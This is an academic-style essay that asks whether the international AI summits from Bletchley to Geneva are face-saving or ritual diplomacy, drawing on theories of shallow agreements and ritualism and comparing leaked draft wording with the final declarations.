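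The Western governments considered taking the subject to a small disarmament conference that worked by consensus. They dropped the idea because, in the Pentagon's view, it made sense only if they were "really serious about it" and ready to ban the weapons themselves. In 1973 the United States proposed instead that experts discuss weapons separately from the large diplomatic conference that was about to revise the laws of war. Sweden accepted, which Mantilla considers its side's critical mistake. About 125 delegations attended the main conference, but only about 45 attended the expert meetings in the Swiss cities of Lucerne and Lugano. The Red Cross had at first chosen these cities for financial reasons. A British document, however, gave a reason for avoiding Geneva that "cannot be stated openly", namely that Blix could gather support more easily there.

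The expert meetings favoured countries with military scientists. Sweden had sponsored research on the wounds that particular weapons cause, and Western delegations answered with their own studies. Few of Sweden's allies could follow the technical argument. The superpowers were competing for the same audience, but they cooperated to limit the harm that competition could do them. In late 1974 a Soviet delegate suggested to the Americans that they coordinate their statements to keep weapons off the main conference's agenda. According to a British memo of 1975, both blocs wanted to give some positive response to humanitarian pressure while resisting bans.

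By then the sceptics had decided they needed proposals of their own. British and American experts drafted rules on land mines, and the Canadians and Dutch drafted rules on incendiary weapons. The Western group eagerly took up a Swiss proposal for a complete ban on weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, which no state reportedly possessed. In 1977 David Hughes-Morgan, who negotiated for the British defence ministry, wrote that the ideal was to be "thoroughly hypocritical", appearing to help while ensuring the work made no real progress.

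The campaigners kept some power to the end. In 1977 Mexico proposed a permanent commission to review weapons, and the vote was 59 to 32 in favour, just short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The sceptics failed to make consensus the formal rule for the final negotiations, but they secured a gentlemen's agreement to seek it. Mexico obtained a review conference and a requirement that any state joining the treaty accept at least two of its three sets of rules. A week before the negotiations ended, the United States dropped its opposition to protecting civilians in sparsely populated areas from incendiary weapons, and the Soviet Union followed.

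The informal habit of consensus continued after the negotiations. It blocked stronger rules on land mines at the review conference, and in 1997 frustrated governments agreed on a ban in Ottawa, outside the conference. According to Mantilla, the same habit now obstructs talks on autonomous weapons. He rejects the idea that face-saving institutions are simply shams, because dissatisfaction with a weak agreement can start a campaign for a stronger one.

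The documents are unusually good evidence of motive because officials wrote them for colleagues, not the public. But they come from one negotiation, which Mantilla chose partly because its result was weak. He did not systematically compare it with cases in which sceptics refused openly or social pressure failed. He also used no Soviet archives, so his evidence of Moscow's motives comes mostly from Western accounts. Many of the frankest passages come from British documents.

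Mantilla's evidence shows that the sceptics worked hard to weaken the treaty, but it cannot show how much stronger the treaty would have been otherwise. Mexican officials feared that the Soviet bloc would stay out if a majority forced through its own rules, and a ban that the largest armies had not joined might have protected few people.

Mantilla's earlier *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules* describes a similar mixture of pressure and face-saving in the 1970s negotiations over the protection of civilians. This second case is not independent of the first, since the two negotiations overlapped. It also complicates the theory, because this time the negotiations produced rules that Mantilla considers crucial, which suggests that governments trying to save face may end up accepting serious obligations.

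### Empty, symbolic and shallow agreements

The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov, who studies environmental diplomacy, offers an account close to Mantilla's. He argues that governments sometimes create "empty" institutions to hide a failed negotiation and make collective inaction look legitimate. One of his examples is the United Nations Forum on Forests, set up in 2000 after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty.

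Unlike Dimitrov, Mantilla treats a weak agreement as a compromise in which opposing camps each give something up. He also tries to explain how the agreement came about, while the literature on empty institutions concentrates on their later failure to work. To apply Mantilla's account, a historian needs to find evidence of a group that pressed for more and a group that privately worked to prevent it. If an institution is empty in Dimitrov's sense, even the governments that wanted more may help to disguise the failure.

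Symbolic compliance, by contrast, can begin with a demanding treaty. Governments have promised in human rights treaties not to torture or murder people, and then done both. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, compared these promises with how 153 states behaved between 1976 and 1999. They scored each state each year from 1 (systematic terror) to 5 (rare repression), using annual reports from the US State Department and, as a second source, Amnesty International. They also counted how many of six core UN human rights treaties each state had ratified.

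They estimated the relationship with ordered probit, a form of regression for outcomes in ranked categories. Their main model controlled for past repression, wealth, trade, population and democracy. States that had ratified more treaties tended to score worse, while those whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organizations tended to score better.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the paradox of empty promises. A government gains legitimacy by ratifying, and since nobody enforces the treaty, it may use that legitimacy to shield further repression. That would be an example of counter-coupling. But ratification by many states also strengthens the norm, which campaigners can use to embarrass governments, including some that never ratified.

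The evidence for the shield is weaker than the evidence that treaties failed to help. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for conditions common to all states in a given year, the estimated effect of ratification halved, from −0.069 to −0.034, and was no longer statistically significant. Like Hathaway's earlier study, theirs could not establish whether ratification itself made repression worse, as they acknowledged.

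Later scholars have disputed even the pessimistic part of the finding. Beth Simmons argued in 2006 that treaties matter most in countries with some experience of democratic accountability, an effect that an average across all states could hide. In 2014 Christopher Fariss argued that human rights monitors had become stricter, looking harder for abuses and counting more acts as abuse, so old and new scores were not comparable. After adjusting for this, he found that states that had ratified the convention against torture showed more respect for human rights, not less. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had foreseen part of the problem with monitoring. They checked reports on 15 states and found no general increase in coverage of torture after ratification, but that check could not rule out a gradual worldwide change in standards.

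A government that complies only symbolically breaks a promise that the text clearly contains. In a face-saving institution, the sceptics have removed the demanding promise before they sign, so they can keep to the text. A good record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that an agreement achieved anything. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) develops this point in detail.

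Downs and his co-authors were answering scholars who had observed that states usually keep their treaties, with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. They compared this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play cleanly by choosing easier music. States likewise tend to choose treaties they can keep.

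They measured an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country would have charged a tariff of 10 per cent anyway, a treaty that caps the tariff at 9 per cent has a depth of one percentage point, and one that caps it at 10 per cent has none. An agreement with little or no depth is shallow, and perfect compliance with it shows only that it required little change.

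They used a simple model of two countries to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Each country gains if both lower their tariffs, but gains more in the short run if it cheats while the other keeps its word. As the agreed cuts grow, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, the countries could sustain a 5 per cent cut by suspending the agreement for two periods whenever one of them cheated. Even the threat of permanent suspension could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern can hold with other numbers.

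Downs and colleagues found many shallow agreements among the best-known treaties. The first strategic arms agreement between the superpowers froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. The second allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it.

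Some later arms treaties made deep cuts with little enforcement, which seems to contradict the argument. They replied that the Soviet political system had changed so much that nobody could judge those cuts against its earlier plans. That is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in their measure. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a determined sceptic can nearly always call a successful treaty shallow.

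Governments can reach a shallow agreement without social pressure, private opposition or deception. They may sincerely agree on a small step because a larger one would be hard to enforce. A weak text is therefore evidence of deflective cooperation only if some government wanted stronger commitments and another worked to prevent them.

### Who wanted more at the AI summits

Neither the published texts nor the press reports of leaked drafts show any government pushing for binding limits on frontier AI. The UK Government's first two stated objectives for Bletchley were a shared understanding of the risks and a process for international collaboration. Some British officials had also hoped for an international testing hub in Britain, which the declaration did not create. According to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), the European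 Commission wanted a process for collaborating on frontier safety and an approach consistent with EU legislation. These aims were more ambitious than a list of principles, but none would have stopped a country or company from building a particular system.

The people who called for binding rules were mostly campaigners and researchers outside the negotiations. Sweden and Mexico, by contrast, took part in the negotiations of the 1970s and could threaten to win a vote. The AI summits produced texts for governments to endorse, and the host decided whom to invite and led the drafting. An outside critic can embarrass a government but cannot force it to choose between accepting a popular proposal and voting against it. Mantilla allows that domestic opinion can add to international pressure, but his theory does not clearly explain what happens when domestic opinion is almost the only pressure.

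The sceptics are also hard to identify, because a signature does not show what a government tried to remove before signing. Social competition may have been present in 2023, when Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, wanted Britain at the forefront of AI and other governments had reason not to leave the subject to him. This is an inference from their situation, and no published document shows that a government signed the Bletchley Declaration because it feared looking irresponsible.

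### What the drafts show

A leaked draft of the Bletchley Declaration, dated 16 October 2023, shows how negotiators changed the wording in the last two weeks. The left column gives phrases that Milligan and Deutsch reported from the draft, and the right column gives the corresponding phrases in the text the UK government published.

| Draft of 16 October | Final declaration |
|---|---|
| AI "must" be safe and trustworthy | AI "should" be safe and trustworthy |
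| Harm from the "most dangerous capabilities" | Harm from the "most significant capabilities" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |

Most of these changes made the text milder. The largest replaced the clause about AI systems seeking influence, which described a specific and alarming danger, with a phrase that could cover almost any failure of a system to do what people want. The change in the last row went the other way, since "serious" is at least as strong as "significant". The warning of catastrophe remained, as did the statement that the developers of the most powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for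 safety.

The leaked draft does not show who asked for the changes or why. Fortune (2023) mentioned a flurry of lobbying before the summit, so companies as well as governments may have influenced the wording. A government that wanted to protect its industry might have removed the clause about AI seeking influence, but so might one whose scientists thought the claim speculative. More importantly, the reported passages of the draft contained no burdensome obligation that a sceptic would have needed to remove. They described the danger more bluntly than the final declaration but required hardly more of the signatories.

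That declaration required little of its signatories. It uses the phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" five times, including in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. Fortune wrote that the text mostly recorded what the signatories already thought about AI's promises and risks. If so, the agreement was shallow from the start, and the late wording changes made little difference to what it required.

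An early draft of the Paris statement promised "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, according to MLex, a news service that covers regulation. Negotiators dropped that promise, along with a passage on the network of AI safety institutes. In the final statement the signatories merely "note" the commitments, and eTrade for all explained that in diplomatic language, noting something falls just short of ignoring it. Monitoring would not have made the commitments binding, but it would have made them harder to ignore quietly.

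The change came before the leaders met, so any bargaining that removed the monitoring took place among officials. The European Commission needed EU governments' approval to sign, so the Council of the EU (2025) recorded the timetable. The Commission presented drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted what it called the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version circulated on 7 February, already contains the word "note".

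Besides promising less on safety, successive drafts promised less on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance, as Hersey (2025) reported on 4 February in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*. If one government had been trying to avoid limits on its AI developers, the cuts would probably have fallen mainly on safety. Such broad cuts look more like an attempt to find wording that dozens of governments could accept, although several sceptics with different objections could have produced the same result.

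The United States does not fit Mantilla's theory, although it is the most obvious candidate. In the theory, a sceptic weakens an agreement so that it can join without giving up much. The United States had reportedly objected to the wording, which was said to include references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders' declaration* (2025). A week before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft dated 30 January, said American officials were unlikely to sign. They did not sign, although the text barely mentioned the risks of AI. A government that publicly refuses even a weak text evidently finds the embarrassment tolerable. Mantilla could answer that the United States was no longer competing for moral leadership on AI in 2025, which would place the case outside his theory rather than contradict it.

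Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its spokesperson complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Britain therefore rejected the declaration partly because it was too vague, whereas British negotiators in the 1970s had wanted vagueness.

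China and France are more plausible candidates, since both signed. MLex reported that a Chinese envoy disparaged the international scientific report on AI safety that came out of Bletchley. France had a motive to make the summit less about danger because it wanted investment in its AI industry, and it announced investment commitments worth more than €109 billion. Safety did move to the margins of the event. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, described how the scientific report was discussed in a back room, while presentations on security threats took place in hotels elsewhere in the city.

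This resembles the decision to send weapons experts to Lucerne and Lugano. But France could set the agenda as host, so it did not need to outmanoeuvre a majority. Deflection also involves hiding one's aims, and France was open about wanting to change the subject to investment and the public interest. The case would be much stronger with proof that France or China privately asked negotiators to drop the monitoring while publicly supporting safety.

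All EU member states approved the Paris statement as a non-binding instrument, but the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that Italy reserved the right to decide later whether to join a new platform for public-interest AI. Italy did so because there were too few details about the platform. Governments often have open and easy ways like this to limit their commitments, so they have less need for secret manoeuvres.

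Less evidence is available for the other summits. No leaked Seoul draft comparable to those from Bletchley and Paris appears to be public. For New Delhi, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that officials had a text ready for endorsement by 13 February, several days before the summit began. That completed text does not show whether negotiators had weakened a bolder proposal or India had started with a modest one to attract as many signatures as possible.

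The central mechanism of Mantilla's theory therefore remains unconfirmed for the AI summits. Negotiators softened some wording at Bletchley and removed a promise of monitoring at Paris, but no public record links either change to a government that feared refusing openly and worked in private to avoid an obligation. The equivalent evidence for the 1970s came from confidential instructions and cables. Britain generally opens its files after 20 years, so the Bletchley papers may not be available until about 2043. The most useful document would be an instruction to British delegates, or a report on another delegation, that set out what a government wanted to appear to support and what it wanted to prevent.

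## Summits as ritual and the idea of ritual cooperation

Any evidence for Mantilla's theory is probably largely in closed files. But a large part of any summit happens in public, where leaders pose together, endorse a text and learn who will host the next meeting. "Ritual cooperation" is a convenient but loose label for this visible side of diplomacy, and no scholar appears to have set it out as a theory. In *Rituals in International Relations*, her introduction to a collection of articles, Mälksoo observed that international relations scholars had only recently begun to study ritual closely. According to *The Logic of Ritual Action* (2024), international theory still lacked a systematic account of why states engage in it.

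The label draws on two lines of research, one on what people create by performing rituals together and the other on ritualism, in which people keep following a norm's procedures after giving up its goal.

### What a performance can create

*Ritual and authority in world politics* (Kustermans, Svensson and colleagues, 2021) uses the anthropologist Roy Rappaport's definition of ritual as "more or less invariant sequences of formal acts and utterances" that the performers did not entirely devise themselves. The definition does not require religion, so it can include a signing ceremony at which a president sits where the staff have put the chair and signs when the others sign.

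In his own chapter, on Byzantine diplomacy, Kustermans starts from the problem that a ruler may know he holds an office but cannot be sure that others regard him as an authority. He can make them feel his power by announcing a bold plan, or make it easier to accept by explaining at length why it serves the common good. A joint ritual can do both, because the weaker parties see who stands at the centre and, by taking part, feel that they share in his authority. Kustermans and Svensson thought this finding relevant to the summits that China now hosts.

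Another contributor, Julia Costa López, studied the fifteenth-century meeting between King João II of Portugal and Bemoim, a Wolof ruler from West Africa. The two had few symbols in common, but performing rites together let Bemoim show deference and João recognise him as a ruler of lower rank. This achievement was fragile because ideas of racial hierarchy worked against it. Her case may help to explain how governments as hostile to one another as those on the New Delhi list could endorse the same AI text, but it gives little reason to expect them to cooperate afterwards.

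Ku and Mitzen (2022), in *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, distinguished the trust that leaders may feel in each other from "system trust", a mostly unspoken confidence that the world consists of states that act like persons and will go on doing so. Their case was the 1985 Geneva summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Other scholars had argued that the two leaders' trust in each other helped to end the Cold War. Ku and Mitzen answered that a handshake could reassure the public only because people watching saw two countries shake hands as well as two men. A summit can strengthen that way of seeing even if the leaders leave without liking or trusting each other.

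Knotter (2020), in *Why declare independence?*, examined why separatist movements keep declaring independence when doing so hardly ever gives them a recognised state. Even when the International Court of Justice found that Kosovo's 2008 declaration had not violated international law, hardly anyone treated the finding as recognition. Knotter suggested that movements declare independence partly to seek recognition, partly to express faith in the state they hope for, and partly to hold their own community together. Aleksandar Pavković had earlier proposed that a declaration's arguments may not matter as long as it follows the expected formula. Knotter found that too dismissive, because the people who declare independence choose whether and how to follow the formula. His argument is theoretical, and he did not test it on particular movements.

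The comparison with the AI summits is imperfect because separatists want to join the society of states, whereas most AI signatories already belong to it. But a small country's place in talks about AI is less secure. When the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the next summit, he urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Such a country may benefit from appearing on the list of signatories even if the text itself is worth nothing.

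Day and Wedderburn (2022), in *Wrestlemania! Summit Diplomacy and Foreign Policy Performance after Trump*, treated a summit's show and substance as inseparable. They borrowed the phrase "theatrical rationality" from Carl Death, who had described summits as places where governments advertise themselves and teach others how to take part. Their main case was Donald Trump's 2018 meeting with Kim Jong Un in Singapore, which they compared to professional wrestling. They argued that both reduce a complicated conflict to a simple story told in a few set pieces for a worldwide audience. *Summitry as the social international* (2025) went further and treated the audience as a product of the performance.

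This approach is useful against critics who assume that anything staged must be unimportant. But if performance always counts as substance, it is hard to say what an empty summit would look like.

### When the procedure outlives the goal

The sociologist Robert Merton gave a clear account of how following rules can become empty. *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) distinguishes the goals that a culture tells people to pursue from the means it approves for pursuing them. Conformists accept both. Innovators, in his sense, keep the goal but drop the approved means, as a swindler does who wants to be rich. Ritualists give up the goal as out of reach but keep following the rules. Merton's other two types are retreatists, who abandon both goals and means, and rebels, who try to replace both.

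Whole groups can become ritualistic when people forget why they adopted a procedure and treat it as an end in itself. Merton's example was the bureaucrat. Merton added in a footnote that such groups may keep claiming that the procedure serves its purpose, and that ritualism has gone furthest when they no longer claim this.

Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking applied the idea to the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's human rights records. They described the process in a 2015 interview with Allegra Lab, *Charlesworth and Larking discuss their new book*. In each cycle of four and a half years, each of the 193 members submits a report and answers other states' questions. It then accepts some of their recommendations, merely notes the rest, and reports on its progress in the next cycle. A government can do all this while remaining indifferent to human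 rights, or even reluctant to protect them.

Charlesworth and Larking did not think ritualism was quite the same as failure. A government that must account for itself regularly and in public may begin to behave differently, whatever its reasons for taking part. At the time no state had refused to participate, but a chapter by Lane and Storey (2026), in *Achieving Universality*, addresses the problem of states that withdraw or do not cooperate, so some governments evidently see the review as more than a harmless formality.

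The AI summits lack the follow-up that gave Charlesworth and Larking some hope. No government has to tell the next summit what it did about the last declaration, and negotiators dropped the promise of monitoring from the Paris draft. A government that goes through the motions at a summit therefore faces much less pressure to do more.

Suppose sixty governments meet to reduce the danger of a new technology. They sign a text, the host gains prestige, and rivals meet in person, but nobody changes a single policy. A scholar of ritual could call the meeting a success because it confirmed who belongs and who leads, while a scholar of ritualism would call it a failure because the governments kept to the procedure and neglected the danger. Both could be right, since they are judging different results. But a government that responds to a question about the danger by praising the turnout has not answered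 it.

### The AI series as a performance

Velasco and colleagues described the AI meetings as an improvised sequence that needed a more formal structure. Without one, the handover from host to host has helped keep the series going. According to the Swiss government, the minister Albert Rösti expressed interest at the Paris summit in hosting. In January 2026 the Swiss Federal Council announced in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that it had prepared its plans with India and that the final decision would come in Delhi. Swiss President Guy Parmelin then announced at the New Delhi summit, in a session attended by the leaders of India and Brazil, that Geneva would host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, as Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported. By October he was calling India a key partner for Geneva, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy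 Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). With two future hosts publicly named, letting the series lapse would be embarrassing.

Participants have also come to expect a joint text at the end of each summit, and it has become natural to judge the text by how many governments endorse it. That number has roughly tripled since Bletchley. It is a sensible measure of a ritual because it shows how many governments take part, but a poor measure of policy because the easiest way to gain endorsements is to require less of the governments that sign.

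Attendance figures have the same weakness. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives about 100 participants for Bletchley, more than 1,000 for Paris and 600,000 for New Delhi. But New Delhi was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation, and it included an AI Expo, so its figure mostly reflects open admission.

The summit admitted civil society, but Alanoca and Okolo relay a complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, that organisers kept it out of the main discussions on the day when the heads of large technology companies appeared. The summit's dates also coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Nelson made her complaint on the only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. If Kustermans is right that a ceremony shows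 people who has authority, such scheduling details matter.

Alanoca and Okolo think the picture people remember from New Delhi shows the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic failing to hold hands. Holding hands would have committed neither company to anything. People noticed that they didn't because they knew what was supposed to happen, which suggests the summits already have a script.

Commerce is part of the summit ritual. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* described the Paris summit as a successful fundraiser, while Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* dismissed it as a celebration of French technological prowess. A trade fair can include plenty of ritual, but companies have an obvious commercial reason to attend, so their attendance can be explained without anthropology.

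The summits' official names have changed along with their content. Bletchley hosted the AI Safety Summit, Seoul the AI Seoul Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. According to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, the original purpose was to let politicians and the heads of frontier AI companies deal with possible threats to humanity's existence. Alanoca and Okolo interpret the later summits as a move away from safety and governance, towards innovation and the promotion of national companies.

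The next meeting, the Geneva AI Summit, will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition and conference centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: using AI to bring prosperity to all, and encouraging its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. It describes this framework as open enough to accommodate new developments. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the summit as the government's delegate. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists two events alongside it, the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good summit and a research symposium on public participation in AI.

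The Swiss emphasis has already shifted. In February 2026 Parmelin said that Geneva would concentrate on international law and common global rules. In July, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Rösti stressed the participation of developing countries and closer links between rule-making, science and practical use. The theme announced in August mentions neither law nor rules. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council puts the expected cost at about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. It hopes for lasting partnerships, initiatives and "joint approaches", and does not mention a declaration.

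### Can a ritual keep changing its subject?

Rappaport's definition of ritual depends on a stable sequence of acts and words, but not on a stable topic. A church service, for example, is still a ritual when the priest preaches on a different text every week. The AI summits have some of this stability in the host's welcome, the presence of company executives, the joint text and the announcement of the next venue. Pavković's remark about formulas also fits them, since the summits have kept a closing text each time its subject changed.

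But four meetings in less than three years make a short tradition, and the hosts have changed the summits' size, guest list, subject and role for business. The summits may be better described as undergoing what the scholar of religion Catherine Bell called ritualisation, the process by which people set some activities apart from ordinary ones and give them special importance. Bell regarded this as a strategy in power relations. Kustermans and Svensson preferred not to assume a strategy in advance, which is wise here too, because different hosts have had different aims.

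The charge of ritualism has more problems. Merton expected ritualistic groups to fear novelty, but the AI summits adopt a new theme almost every year. None of his five types covers people who keep a procedure but attach a new goal to it. If France wanted its summit to attract investment, it was pursuing a goal, with some success. To establish that a host was ritualistic, a critic would have to show that it still claimed to be trying to make frontier AI safe but had quietly given up on that aim.

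The publicity for Geneva offers some support for such a charge. Point Zero Forum's *From Bletchley to Geneva*, which advertises a panel for the finance industry, presents the summit as the moment when "summit declarations finally become durable governance frameworks." That resembles the story in Merton's footnote, in which each repetition is still a step towards the original purpose. Geneva may still produce such frameworks, and at least some people around the event want more than another declaration. Contributors to a consultation reported in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) asked for practical governance and tools that would remain useful after the summit.

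### Do repeated declarations lose their force?

Floridi compares repeated declarations to an inflated currency, but expects their value to fall unevenly. A first declaration may set the agenda, and a second may reinforce it. By the tenth or twentieth, a new declaration adds little and may even do harm by drawing attention to the fact that nothing followed from the earlier ones.

Floridi calls this the crying wolf effect. In Aesop's fable, the villagers stop coming because the shepherd boy lies. In Floridi's version, the boy tells the truth about the wolf, but the villagers have learned that nobody will do anything about it.

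Floridi gives three reasons for the decline. People tire of hearing that every summit is historic. When important actors do not change their behaviour, people begin to suspect that the summits are a show, and the suspicion spreads to other institutions. Companies and governments face the same incentives as before, so they adopt the language of responsibility and change little else. Much of this is unplanned, because each organisation wants to prove its relevance by publishing something. But powerful actors may also encourage many weak texts to avoid a strong one. As with Mantilla's sceptics, readers cannot tell from the finished document which of these happened.

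There are many international meetings on AI governance. Rösti announced the dates of the Geneva summit at another of them, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew participants from more than 170 countries.

Floridi's evidence for the decline is weaker than his account of the crowding. He cites psychological research showing that people respond less to repeated warnings when nothing happens afterwards, but that research concerns false alarms, and he insists that the alarm about AI is true. His main precedent is the technology industry, which produced hundreds of voluntary codes and ethics boards between 2004 and 2019 with little effect on its leaders. Floridi advised several of these bodies and regrets how little they changed. Yet binding European laws eventually followed. The empty codes may have helped bring about those laws by discrediting self-regulation, in which case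 many weak declarations could eventually have the same effect. Floridi replies that the European Union had the power to legislate, and that no comparable global authority exists.

His argument also fits the summit texts less well than he suggests. He writes that Bletchley, Seoul and Paris each pledged historic cooperation on AI safety, but this is hardly true of Paris. After Seoul, the governments largely stopped warning about the dangers of AI. If people now pay less attention to those dangers, weariness with repeated summit warnings cannot be the whole reason.

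It is also unclear where to start counting. Floridi mentions a survey that had found 84 documents of AI ethics principles by 2019. If all of those count, Bletchley came long after the twentieth text and should have had almost no effect, yet its admirers credit it with new safety institutes and a scientific report. If the count starts at Bletchley, New Delhi produced only the fifth text, which is too early for the steep decline he predicts.

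Floridi says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. That test is fair but slow. A quicker one would count how often legislators, regulators and budget officials cited each declaration as a reason for acting in the year after its summit. The period must be the same for each declaration because older ones have had longer to collect citations, so the count for New Delhi cannot be completed until February 2027. Drafting records would also help, because officials seldom fight over words that they expect everyone to ignore. By that reasoning, the American and British refusals to sign in Paris suggest that a signature still meant something in 2025, although a refusal can also be a performance.

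Even good citation figures would not isolate the effect of repetition, because the subject, host, signatories and US politics all changed from one summit to the next. An experiment could do better if researchers showed officials in several countries the same declaration, told half that it was the first of its kind and the other half that it was the fifth, and asked what they expected governments to do next. Researchers could also compare the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, with those of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Both restate familiar ideas, but only the OECD's are backed by regular peer review, so Floridi's theory implies that the OECD's should have kept more of their force.

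The growing list of signatories is consistent with either interpretation. Floridi could say that governments sign freely because a signature now means little, while a scholar of ritual could say that the community is expanding. Ku and Mitzen, who also compare their subject to money, help to show how both could be true by distinguishing confidence that an institution exists from satisfaction with how well it works. People keep using banknotes during inflation, and they might likewise keep believing that governments are jointly in charge of AI while expecting less and less from each declaration.

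### Does calling it a ritual explain anything?

The word "ritual" only renames what anyone can see on television unless it comes with a claim about what would have happened without the ritual. Ku and Mitzen make such a claim about the 1985 summit. They argue that if it had been only a meeting of two minds, its political effects would have been short-lived at best and destabilising at worst. This is a hypothesis rather than a finding, because they draw it from a new reading of a single case.

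If Kustermans is right that performing together creates authority, governments that took part in an AI summit's closing ceremony should later cite the declaration more, and defer more to the host, than governments that missed it and added their names afterwards. Researchers could look for this difference, although the Bletchley and New Delhi texts have too few late signatories for firm conclusions, and keen governments are more likely to attend. Still, if researchers found no difference among equally keen governments, the ceremony would probably have added little authority to the text.

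The summits also have plainer explanations than ritual. The Swiss government has said that hosting would strengthen the country's position as a centre of research and innovation, which is reason enough to volunteer. Publicity and investment explain the exhibition halls and the executives, but they explain less well why hosts take the trouble to negotiate a closing text that critics will call empty.

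The Geneva summit may provide some evidence of whether the declarations are rituals. If the Swiss drop the declaration and no government objects, it was probably just a convenient way to end a meeting. If governments insist on one but cannot say what it should commit them to, the case for ritual becomes stronger. If they agree on named duties, a deadline and a report to the hosts in the Emirates, it will be much harder to accuse them of ritualism.

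## Whether the declarations contradict the governments' conduct

A summit can succeed as a ceremony whatever its participants do afterwards, but a government is hypocritical only if its conduct contradicts a statement it endorsed. The relevant conduct is easy to find. It is harder to find statements that the conduct contradicts, because officials wrote most of the five documents in terms that no government could violate.

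### What the signatories wrote

In most of those sentences, the signatories did one of four things. They stated a belief, which may be false or insincere but can't be broken by a later act. They encouraged other people, usually companies, to behave well. They expressed an intention without specifying how much they would do, when, or which of them would do it. Occasionally, they came close to promising an act that an outsider could later check.

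| Document | Belief | Encouragement | Intention | Closest to a promised act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | "AI also poses significant risks" | "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about their safety plans | "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | "look forward to meeting again in 2024" |
| Seoul, leaders | "safety is a key element" of responsible innovation | "call for enhanced international cooperation" | "strive to promote cooperation on safety research" | "will actively include" others in discussions |
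| Seoul, ministers | "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks" | "encourage AI developers and deployers" to consider energy use | "plan to share best practices" | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris | The benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" | "Encouraging AI deployment" that improves working life | "will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | "commitment to initiate a Global Dialogue" at the UN |
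| New Delhi | "Affordable AI systems may expand access to AI" | "encouraging international collaboration" on skills | "look forward to continued cooperation" | None |

Deciding which column a sentence belongs in takes some judgement. In the Bletchley text that the UK government published, the signatories "affirm" something five times and "resolve" to do something four times. They resolve to work together, to intensify and sustain their cooperation, to support a network of safety research and to sustain a global dialogue. A generous reader might count each of these as a promise, but none has a minimum or an end point, so a government could arguably do all four by sending one official to one workshop.

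The leaders at Seoul were even more tentative. In their Statement of Intent, which the Australian government reproduces, they express a "shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding, then list what those steps "may include".

Judging by the verbs alone, the Seoul ministers bound themselves more tightly to spreading AI than to making it safe. They described themselves as "committed" four times: to an environment that helps AI-driven innovation, to making AI resources more available to researchers, to AI education, and to advancing AI technologies. They never used the word about safety. Instead, they wrote that they "recognize our role to establish frameworks" for managing the risks of frontier AI, which acknowledges a duty without promising to carry it out. They also planned to share evaluation datasets, but only "as appropriate".

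At Paris the signatories mostly reported things they had already done, such as launching a platform for public-interest AI. In New Delhi they took more care than at any earlier summit to avoid obligations. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the copy on Vikaspedia (2026), an Indian public information site, and near the end the signatories "remain committed", but only to "advancing our shared aspirations".

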